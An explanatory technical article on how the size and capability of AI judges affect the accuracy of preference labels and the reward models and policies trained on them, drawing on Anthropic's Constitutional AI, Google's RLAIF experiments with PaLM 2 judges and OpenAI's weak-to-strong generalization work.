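# How the size and capability of an AI judge affect the preference labels used to train reward models

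## What a preference label is and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use these scores late in training. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of these reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses, together called a preference pair, and assigns a preference label, which marks one response as better.

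Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many developers now have a language model label the pairs instead. This model is called a judge (or a labeler, annotator or supervisor in some papers), and reinforcement learning on its labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. A judge with a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, needs very roughly a hundred times the computation per pair. The paper points out that a large judge need not be prohibitively expensive, because it labels each pair once and isn't used in the reinforcement learning that follows. Whether the larger judge is worth the extra expense depends on how much better its labels are and whether they produce a better reward model, since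 the labels can improve without the reward model improving.

### From labels to scores

A label says only which of two responses is better, and a reward model has to turn many such marks into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between the two:

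P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response marked as better, y⁻ the other one, and r the score. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training then adjusts r so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which means making this quantity, the Bradley–Terry loss, small:

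L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

E stands for the average over all labeled pairs. If the reward model scores the marked response two points above the other, the pair's loss is 0.13; if it scores the marked response two points below, the loss is 2.13 and the pair has a strong effect on the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, the scores have no natural zero, and adding five points to every response to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A wrong label enters the loss exactly as a correct one does, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two from a single pair.

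Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces r with a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen starting model.

### How a judge labels a pair

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that works from instructions alone. Lee and colleagues' prompt describes the task, sometimes gives worked examples, then presents the text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Lee and colleagues take the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and apply a softmax, which converts them into two probabilities that add up to one.

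They do this twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and average the results. This reduces the effect of position bias, a judge's tendency to choose a response because of where it appears, which Lee and colleagues found to be worse in smaller judges. Suppose response A gets 0.8 when it appears first and 0.4 when it appears second. The average is 0.6, so the label is [0.6, 0.4]. This is a soft label, which records how strongly the judge leans. In this example, the judge preferred the first response both times, but the label favors A because the preference was stronger when A came first. If a judge reacts only to position, averaging produces [0.5, 0.5], which expresses no preference.

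Soft labels need a small change to the loss. If d is A's score minus B's, the pair above contributes −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), which is smallest when A leads by about 0.4 points. With a hard label of [1, 0], the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

A trained judge learns from existing preference labels before it labels new pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) bypass the last layer of a small pretrained model, add one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on human-labeled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. To label a new pair, the judge scores both responses and chooses the one with the higher score. This kind of judge is therefore a small reward model, and a larger network trained on its labels learns from its scores. Because the judge scores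 each response separately, the order of the responses can't bias it. Afzali and colleagues also use the gap between the two scores to measure confidence, defined as 2(σ(gap) − 0.5), which is 0 for a tie and approaches 1 for a wide gap. This method requires human labels at the start, and the judge learns the habits of those particular annotators, including their mistakes.

### Size and capability

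A judge's size is its parameter count. Its capability is what it can do, and this can change for many reasons while its size stays the same. A recent model may label better than an older one several times as large because it was trained on more or better data. Fine-tuning on preference labels can give a tiny model a skill that a much larger prompted model lacks. The prompt also affects a judge's accuracy, even though it doesn't change the parameters. When Lee and colleagues had a judge write out its reasons before choosing, its accuracy on pairs of summaries rose from 76.1% to 77.5%. When they added eight worked examples to a more detailed prompt, the same judge's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 69.8%.

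The parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of parameters but send each token through only a few of them. The total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while the active parameters, those used to process a given token, determine most of the computation. A model with 400 billion total parameters and 20 billion active ones is a very large judge by the first count but a mid-sized one by the second, and we can't know in advance which count will better predict the quality of its labels.

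A comparison between judges isolates the effect of size only if the judges belong to the same model family and generation, had the same kind of training, and got the same prompt. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Label accuracy and its ceiling

The standard measure is label accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches a reference label, usually one from a human annotator. Random guessing would score about 50%. Soft labels are rounded before the comparison, so [0.6, 0.4] counts as a preference for the first response.

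The trouble is that reference labels are wrong too. Let the judge be right with probability p and the reference with probability h, and let their errors be independent. With only two possible labels, judge and reference agree when both are right, which has probability ph, and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − h). Hence

agreement = ph + (1 − p)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + p(2h − 1)

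If h = 0.75, a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 72.5%, and a perfect judge scores 75%. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% therefore raises the score by 7.5 points. If scores on such a benchmark level off in the low seventies as judges get larger, the judges may have stopped improving, or the reference labels may be too unreliable to show the improvement.

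The same algebra turns up in work on using judges to estimate how often people prefer one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a more general form with separate error rates for the two possible verdicts, which reduces to the expression above when the rates are equal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates on a small set of human-labeled examples and uses them to correct the raw score. For label accuracy the corresponding correction is

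p = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

Putting published numbers into the correction can give an impossible accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in their summarization dataset, and their best judge matched the human label on 78%. With h = 0.75, the judge's corrected accuracy is 106%.

Part of the error is treating the rate at which people agree with each other as h. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time, independently, agree on only about 75% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). The agreement figure therefore suggests an h of about 0.85, and the judge's 78% then corresponds to a p of about 0.9. But Lee and colleagues also kept only summary pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence, which presumably raises h above 0.85 and lowers the estimate of p, so p can only be given as a range.

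The shakier assumption is that the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give an example in which 90% of the reference labels are correct. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but so can a classifier that is only 80% correct, if it repeats all the references' mistakes and adds an equal number of its own. If its errors were independent, it would score 74%. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that the errors of people and classifiers are uncorrelated, mainly because machines pick up on different features than people do. Language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so it seems just as likely that judge and annotator will make the same mistakes, such as being swayed by a confident tone. Measured accuracy can then be higher than the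 formula allows, and can even exceed h.

Some preference pairs may also have no right answer. If the choice is a matter of taste, disagreement between annotators reflects differences between people, and p has no clear meaning. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the judge against one rater at a time in such cases and averaging the scores. The best possible judge would always pick the majority's favorite, but it would be marked wrong whenever the rater was in the minority. Its accuracy would therefore also have a ceiling, even though no one had made a mistake.

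### Gain per doubling

To compare experiments that use judges of very different sizes, it helps to express the benefit of size as one number: the percentage points of label accuracy added each time the parameter count doubles. For two judges with N₁ and N₂ parameters and accuracies A₁ and A₂,

gain per doubling = (A₂ − A₁) / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

If a judge with 2 billion parameters is 64% accurate and one with 16 billion from the same model family is 73% accurate, accuracy rises nine percentage points over three doublings in size, or an average of three points per doubling. This calculation requires parameter counts, so nobody can do it for the PaLM 2 judges of Lee and colleagues, whose sizes are given only as XS, S and L.

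The measured gain is an average over the interval, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rises faster in one part than in another. Noisy reference labels also reduce it. By the agreement formula, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (2h − 1), so at h = 0.75 it is half the true gain. Benchmarks with different references can therefore give different gains for the same two judges. On 500 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so a one-point gain from a single doubling would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

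### What random errors cost

Code each label as +1 if it favors response A and −1 if it favors B, and let m be the average label that careful annotators would give a pair. Now flip each label with probability e, regardless of the pair. The average becomes

(1 − e)m + e(−m) = (1 − 2e)m

Label errors at a rate e below 50% shrink the average preference signal by the factor (1 − 2e) but don't change its direction. If the pair is contested, the scatter of individual labels around their average stays close to 1, and averaging over n labels reduces that scatter in proportion to 1/√n. Detecting the weaker signal as clearly as before therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Labels that are 90% correct (e = 0.1) need about 1.6 times as many pairs as perfect labels. Labels that are 70% correct need 6.25 times as many, which is four times the number for the 90% labels. At 60% the factor is 25,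 and at 50% no amount of data is enough.

If responses are cheap to generate, a judge that needs four times as many pairs but costs a tenth as much per pair may be cheaper overall. Under the rule, a given gain in accuracy also lowers the factor more when the judge is less accurate. Going from 60% to 63% lowers it from 25 to about 15, while going from 94% to 97% lowers it from 1.3 to 1.1.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a version of the rule for DPO. Their bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), and the number of pairs sufficient for a given quality grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof requires strict conditions: every label flips with the same probability, the learner knows that probability and corrects the loss for it, the policy has a simple log-linear form, and the data covers the possible responses well. Chowdhury and colleagues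 show that the corrected loss can also be used for reward models, but their bound is for policies. Because it is an upper bound, a real network might need fewer pairs than it implies.

The averaging argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that annotators would disagree about a pair. If they would all agree, error-free labels for that pair would not vary, and by the same calculation it would take about nine labels of 70% accuracy, rather than four, to match one label of 90% accuracy.

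Experiments with deliberately flipped labels broadly support the rule. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a reward model to score film reviews for positive sentiment, using 10,000 pairs of reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The policy trained with this reward model reached an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. With the corrected loss, it reached 0.94. The drop in reward is small for a flip rate at which the rule predicts that training needs 25 times as much data, but the task is easy and the pairs were picked to have a clear winner.

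Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a harder test, using DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 19,852 general-purpose preference pairs. They compared each policy with one trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean that flipping labels did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Correcting the training loss for the known flip rate raised these to 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%. A separate reward model decided which policy won. The unflipped labels presumably also contained errors, which would make the true error rates higher than the stated ones. With the number of pairs held fixed, even purely random errors make the policy worse, and correcting for their known rate recovers only part of the lost performance.

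Real labeling errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by raising the chance of a correct label from 50% when the responses are equally good to nearly 100% when one is much better. Errors distributed this way are probably less harmful than evenly spread ones, because mislabeling two almost equally good responses misleads the reward model only slightly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels for 300,000 comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model, which also concentrates errors in close pairs, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper conjectures that more samples would let the noise average out.

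### Errors that do not average out

The last few paragraphs assume that a judge's errors are random, but label accuracy doesn't show whether they are. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate, but one errs at random and the other errs whenever the worse response is longer. Given enough pairs, a reward model trained on the first judge's labels learns the right ordering. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels learns to favor longer responses, and more pairs only make it learn this bias more precisely.

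Luo and colleagues analyse flipped labels in a model where the true preference is a direction in a space of features. If flips are random and the features are spread symmetrically, ordinary DPO with plenty of data finds the right direction and only underestimates the strength of the preference. Flips that depend on a feature can make DPO learn a different direction, even when they affect a minority of pairs. In their simulations, the error in direction was 0.15 with clean labels, 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with flips tied to a feature irrelevant to the true preference, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. Random flips therefore also increase the error in direction when data is finite. Correcting for the overall flip rate did not change the 0.59 error, because that correction treats every pair alike.

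*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) provides a comparable measurement outside preference learning, for a classifier trained on labels from a language model. Interpolating between its runs gives an accuracy loss of about 0.1 points when 3.5% of labels are wrong at random, and about 1.3 points when the same share of labels is wrong because easily confused categories are swapped. It is unknown whether the ratio between these losses would be similar for reward models.

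Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge can make an estimated win rate look more accurate than it is, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested how often a confidence interval (such as a 95% interval) computed from a judge's raw verdicts contains the win rate given by human labels. The interval nearly always contained that win rate when the judge's errors cancelled out, but never did when the bias was large.

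A bias is even harder to detect when the human reference labels share it. Annotators tend to favor longer responses, so Lee and colleagues adjusted their human win rates for length. A judge with the same bias matches the reference labels more often, which raises its label accuracy, but the reward model trained on its labels learns to score padded responses higher.

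## Labelers of different sizes at Anthropic and Google, 2022–2023

In 2022, developers who trained chatbots on preferences usually paid people for tens of thousands of labels. Over the next year or so, researchers at Anthropic and Google tried using language models as the labelers, and both groups measured how the judge's size affected its accuracy. The accuracies below come from judges that are now several generations old, and a current model of the same size would probably label much better. The Google group also trained a policy using its smallest judge's labels, and the judge's size seemed to matter much less to the finished policy than one would expect from its label accuracy.

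### Anthropic's comparison questions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without human labels about harm. People write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and an AI judge uses it to decide which of two responses is less harmful. Before using a judge this way, the researchers checked whether language models could pick the better response.

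Bai and colleagues' test had 438 pairs of responses. Of these, 221 came from an earlier Anthropic project, in which researchers wrote conversations between a person and an assistant, ended each with two possible responses, and ranked the two for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By 2022, models could pick the better response in well over 90% of these pairs, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones, most of them about subtle kinds of harm. In some, the worse response is evasive and the better one engages with the question without doing harm.

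Anthropic's researchers tested judges of up to 52 billion parameters. Some were prompted with each pair of responses as a multiple-choice question and answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Others were preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models, trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The prompted judges became more accurate as they grew. Written reasoning helped the larger models significantly, so accuracy rose faster with size when the judges used it, and averaging over five samples of reasoning added a little more. Even the largest prompted judges were apparently still less accurate than the preference models, since Bai and colleagues describe them only as "becoming competitive" and take the trend as a sign that judges above 52 billion parameters would match the preference models. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, so the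 exact gain per doubling of model size can't be determined. The test also had only 438 pairs, 217 of them harder. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.9 points on the full set and 2.7 on the harder pairs, so the small gain from averaging could be noise.

The judges differed in training as well as size. Some were only pretrained, while others had also gone through reinforcement learning on human labels for helpfulness. The second group had more training in following instructions, so judges of the same size could differ in capability.

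The comparison with the preference models was probably also uneven. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that when they collected their human harmlessness labels, the instructions to annotators tended to reward evasive answers. On some of the new questions, the evasive answer was the wrong one. A preference model that had learned its annotators' preferences well would lose points on those questions, so the prompted judges look closer to it than they would on pairs labeled by the same annotators.

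I would expect the reference labels to be unusually reliable, because the people who wrote the pairs also decided which response was better.

That would explain how scores above 90% were possible. In training, however, the judge compared two responses sampled from the same model, which are likely to be closer in quality than two responses written to contrast. The method was designed to avoid human labels, so these pairs had none, and the judge's accuracy on them is unknown.

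In an appendix, Bai and colleagues describe a similar test, in which models judged whether an assistant's behavior in a conversation was harmful or ethical. The test used 254 conversations that both a crowdworker and an independent reviewer had placed at an extreme of a five-point harmfulness scale. This excludes the conversations that people would argue about, so this test too measures judges on clear cases. Worked examples and written reasoning again improved accuracy significantly.

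### Confidence in Anthropic's labels

To produce each training label, the judge read a few worked examples, a conversation, one of sixteen principles drawn at random, and two responses marked (A) and (B). Its probabilities for the two options became a soft label. The 52-billion-parameter judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on the new comparison questions, so an option it gave a 70% probability was correct roughly 70% of the time. Soft labels led to much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

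Written reasoning made the judge's probabilities poorly calibrated. Once the judge had argued for (A), it usually gave (A) a probability close to 1, whether or not the argument was good. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so a label of 0.99 became 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the best-fitting score lead is log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 points, for a label of 0.99, but only 0.4 points for a label of 0.6. Clamping between 0.2 and 0.8 improved the results slightly, and the tighter range improved them further. Label accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement, because clamping never changes which response wins.

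The preference model learned from 182,831 pairs that the judge labeled for harmlessness and 135,296 that people labeled for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting policies significantly less harmful than policies trained on human labels alone. The policy was slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful when the judge wrote out its reasoning.

These results can't show how the judge's labels compared in quality with human ones, because too much else differed. The policies trained on the judge's labels started from a model that Bai and colleagues had already fine-tuned on harmless responses, while the others started from a plain pretrained model. The crowdworkers who compared the policies were also newly told to prefer answers that weren't evasive, which put policies trained on the older human labels at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues also didn't repeat the training of one policy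 with labels from judges of different sizes. Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), describes a preference model with 175 billion parameters trained on the same mixture of human and AI labels. This model is well above 52 billion parameters, but it learned from the labels, and the earlier projection was about the judges that produce them.

### Three sizes of PaLM 2

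Lee and colleagues varied the judge's size on a single task, choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, for which every pair had human labels. The judges were the extra-small (XS), small (S) and large (L) versions of PaLM 2, a model family that Google introduced in 2023. All three had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. The last column of the table is an estimate that is explained below and does not come from the paper.

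| Judge | Label accuracy | Same position chosen in both orders | Estimated accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 79% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 84% |

Accuracy rose by 11.1 points from XS to S and by 4.2 points from S to L. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error below one point, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either gain. Without parameter counts, we can't tell whether the gain per doubling in size was shrinking. If S were ten times as large as XS, and L twice as large as S, it would have risen from 3.3 points to 4.2.

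The filter for confident annotators selected pairs that were easier than average, so L's 78% isn't directly comparable with the 73–77% agreement among people, which is for the whole dataset. The filter may also help explain why L looked worse at judging dialogue, where Lee and colleagues didn't apply it. With the best prompt for each task, L matched the human label on 69.1% of pairs for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

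All three judges apparently used the same prompt, which gave detailed instructions and asked for written reasoning. Lee and colleagues had tried eleven prompts with L on summarization, and this one did best. Bai and colleagues had found that written reasoning helped mainly the larger models, so XS might have done better with a simpler prompt, which would have narrowed the gap between sizes. L scored 1.9 points higher with the best prompt than with the plainest one, a little under half of the difference between S and L.

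The two groups got different results when they sampled the reasoning several times and averaged. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain from averaging over five samples. When Lee and colleagues averaged over sixteen, L's accuracy fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, dropping further as they allowed more randomness in the sampling. Using four samples instead of sixteen made almost no difference. The 78.0% came from a single piece of reasoning generated without randomness, so the drop may be due more to randomness making each piece of reasoning worse than to the averaging.

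### How much of the gap is position bias?

Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias partly explains why the smaller judges did worse. They showed every pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times, and so a different summary each time. XS did this on more than half of the pairs. The direction of the bias also changed with size. When L was inconsistent, it favored the first summary 94% of the time, whereas S favored the second 91% of the time and XS 99% of the time. A fixed penalty on the first position, set to correct L's bias, would therefore make the two smaller judges worse.

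The paper doesn't work out what the bias cost in accuracy, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a judge's label is no better than a coin toss on the share q of pairs where it was inconsistent, and that it is correct with probability c on the rest. Then

label accuracy = 0.5q + c(1 − q), so c = (label accuracy − 0.5q) / (1 − q)

For XS, c = (0.627 − 0.28) / 0.44, or about 79%. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L. So when XS picked the same summary in both orders, it was right almost as often as S. If XS had been inconsistent on only 21% of pairs, like S, and had kept its 79% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been 72.8%. On this estimate, position bias accounts for about 10 of the 11 percentage points between XS and S, but only about 1 of the 4 between S and L. The other 3 come from higher accuracy on the consistent pairs.

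The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labels on inconsistent pairs are no better than a coin toss. After averaging over the two orders, the label on such a pair still leans toward one summary, and this lean may contain some information. If these labels were right 55% of the time for XS and S, position bias would explain only about 6 of the 11 points, and at 60% it would explain about 2. There is some reason to think the true figure is close to 50%. Bai and colleagues saw probabilities near 0 or 1 once a judge had written out its reasoning. If the XS judge behaved the same way, its two opposite verdicts would nearly cancel, and tiny differences would decide the label. But nobody published the accuracy on the inconsistent pairs alone, which would settle the question.

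Position bias may also be a symptom of a judge's weakness as well as a cause of its errors. A judge that can't tell two summaries apart has little besides their position to go on, so it will look biased on the pairs it doesn't understand. Lee and colleagues lean toward this explanation, suggesting that larger models are more capable and therefore judge more by content. If they are right, removing the bias from XS would not bring it to 79% on the pairs where it had been inconsistent, because those pairs are harder. The rates in the table are for PaLM 2 with one particular prompt, so newer small judges need to be measured separately.

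### From XS labels to a finished policy

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used L as the judge and started the reward models and policies from XS. They then repeated the summarization experiment with XS as the judge. The baseline in both summarization experiments was XS fine-tuned to write summaries, without training on preferences. Human evaluators ranked summaries from the policies, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained policy to the baseline.

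| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over the baseline | Win rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Human annotators | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

The difference between the two judges shrinks at each stage. It is 15.3 points in label accuracy, 7.8 points in reward model accuracy and 3 points in win rate, and the difference in win rate disappears after correcting for length. These are different measures, so the numbers can't be subtracted from one another.

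The reward model trained on XS labels scored higher than the labels themselves. Lee and colleagues tested it on held-out human preferences, apparently without the filter for confident annotators, so its test pairs were probably harder than the judge's. A reward model can be more accurate than its training labels if many of the label errors are random. Position bias is likely to produce such errors, because the reward model scores one summary at a time and so can't learn to favor the second position. The inconsistent pairs therefore add mostly noise, and with soft labels much of that noise may be close to [0.5, 0.5], which has little effect on the scores.

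Random errors can still increase the amount of data needed. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, it would take about five times as many pairs labeled by XS as by L to give an equally clear signal. Mistakes in the human reference labels don't affect this ratio if they are independent of the judges' mistakes, because they reduce both judges' margins above chance by the same factor. The full summarization dataset has 92,000 pairs, which may have been enough for XS labels to work despite the noise.

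Lee and colleagues report that the difference between win rates of 68% and 71% is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that L's labels were better, not evidence that the labels were equally good.

The paper does not directly compare the policy trained on XS labels with the one trained on L labels, which would have been more informative than comparing their win rates over a shared baseline. Its other experiments show that those win rates are a poor guide to the result of a direct comparison. Policies with win rates of 71% and 73% each won half of their direct comparisons, a pair at 71% and 74% won 48% and 52%, and a pair at 63% and 67% won 41% and 59%. A three-point difference could therefore correspond to anything from a tie to a clear preference. The win rates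 also seem to vary between rounds of evaluation. The same recipe, with L as the judge and the same prompt, beat the baseline 71% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, a larger difference than the one between XS and L.

In the main experiment, the policy trained on L labels also wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters against the baseline's 132, and evaluators tend to prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. This lowered both policies' win rates to 59%. The correction is crude, as they admit, because it assumes that the regression correctly captures the relationship between length and preference. The extra length may also have let the summaries cover more of the post, and the correction would remove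 that benefit along with any advantage from padding.

In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, the reward model that agreed less often with held-out human preferences produced the better policy. They trained two policies on labels from L, changing only the judge's prompt. Label accuracy was 76.1% with the plain prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one, which included written reasoning. The reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time when trained on labels from the plain prompt, and 74.2% when trained on labels from the detailed one. Evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction.

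A 1.9-point difference in label accuracy thus accompanied a significant difference between policies, while the 15.3-point difference between XS and L did not. The policy trained on labels from L's plain prompt beat the baseline 63% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained on XS labels, although both had a length-corrected win rate of 59%. Each condition had only one policy, so some of this is probably luck in training or evaluation. The prompt may also have changed which mistakes the judge made, and this may have mattered more than how many it made.

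The other two tasks gave similar results. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on L's labels was 67.8% accurate and the one trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate, but the resulting policies beat the baseline 63% and 64% of the time. On harmlessness, the reward models were 69.7% and 72.1% accurate, but evaluators judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on L's labels and 76% from the one trained on human labels. The accuracy test favors reward models trained on human labels because the held-out pairs come from the same annotation project. A reward model that disagrees with those annotators scores lower on the test but can still train the policy equally well.

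### The small judge as a direct reward

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version, the XS judge reads each response that the policy writes during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each:

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

A judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 therefore gives a score of 7.5, which Lee and colleagues rescale to between −1 and 1.

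The policy trained this way beat the summarization baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after length correction. The 74% rate was significantly higher than the 68% for the policy that learned from XS labels through a reward model. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred the first 60% of the time (56% after length correction). On helpfulness, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model, the win rate over the baseline was 66%.

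Lee and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Some of the judge's information may be lost when a reward model learns from its labels. The reward model may also become outdated, because it learns from responses written before reinforcement learning, and the policy's responses become less like those as training continues. A third reason seems at least as plausible for XS. Rating one response at a time avoids the order effect that appeared on 56% of pairs. If so, part of the XS judge's low label accuracy comes from the format of the question, and the 62.7% figure understates how well it can judge a summary.

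The disadvantage is that the judge has to run throughout training. Labeling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes about 184,000 judgments. Lee and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs made eight passes over the roughly 117,000 Reddit posts in the training set. A run of that length would take more than 900,000 ratings, and each new run would need new ratings. Lee and colleagues chose XS for this experiment to save computation.

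### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated the savings from AI labels using the prices of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, instead of the cost of running PaLM 2. A summarization prompt averaged 830 tokens, and the judge's reasoning averaged 61. At $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, judging a pair in both orders cost about $0.06. Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a post and two summaries totaling 304 words. Labeling 92,000 pairs would cost a little over $5,000 with the judge and about $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge.

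Even a judge ten times as expensive as GPT-4 would have cost slightly less than human annotators. For a developer who has already decided to use AI labels, a smaller judge is a better comparison than human annotators. If XS labels need five times as many pairs as L labels, L is cheaper as long as it costs less than five times as much per pair, including the cost of generating the responses. Above that price, buying more labels from XS would be cheaper, but only if its errors are random enough to average out.

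## Reward models trained on labels from smaller models at OpenAI

When Lee and colleagues used their smallest judge, the reward model trained on its labels was the same size. In late 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried reward models much larger than the judge. Their main concern was that if AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using small models in place of the people and large models in place of the future systems. One of their three main tasks was reward modeling, using human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

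### Judge, student and ceiling

The judge is a small pretrained model trained on human labels for half of the comparisons. It then scores both responses in each remaining pair, and the sigmoid of the score difference is the pair's soft label. The student is a larger pretrained model trained for one pass on these soft labels. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, trained on human labels instead. Its accuracy indicates what the student could have reached with better labels.

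All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had the same general architecture and pretraining data, which makes this a cleaner test of scale than most. Across the three tasks, the largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues give model sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's pretraining computation, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the parameter count, so the gain per doubling of parameter count can't be calculated.

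To compare pairs of models, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between judge and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − judge accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − judge accuracy)

A student that performs no better than its judge has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches its ceiling has a PGR of 100%. In a side experiment on image recognition, the judge was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%. A newer vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. A less capable student had a higher PGR, 58%, but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. A student with a higher PGR can still be the worse model because PGR measures how much of the gap between the judge and the student's own ceiling is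 closed.

### How much of the gap the reward models closed

The larger reward models usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. The share recovered almost never exceeded 20%, even when judge and student were fairly close in size, and it stayed roughly constant or rose slightly as the difference in size grew.

The definition of PGR can be rearranged to show what this means for someone choosing a judge:

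student accuracy = (1 − PGR) × judge accuracy + PGR × ceiling accuracy

If PGR is 10%, a judge with 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 70% give a student with 61% accuracy. Replacing the judge with one at 65% raises the student to 65.5%, while keeping the original judge and using a larger student with a ceiling of 75% raises it only to 61.5%. As long as PGR stays near 10%, a one-point gain in judge accuracy improves the student nine times as much as a one-point gain in the ceiling, so a large reward model does little to make up for a poor judge.

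Results were much better on 22 language benchmarks, which Burns and colleagues converted to two-way classification tasks such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is correct. PGR was above 20% even with very weak judges and far larger students. It rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest judge and largest student.

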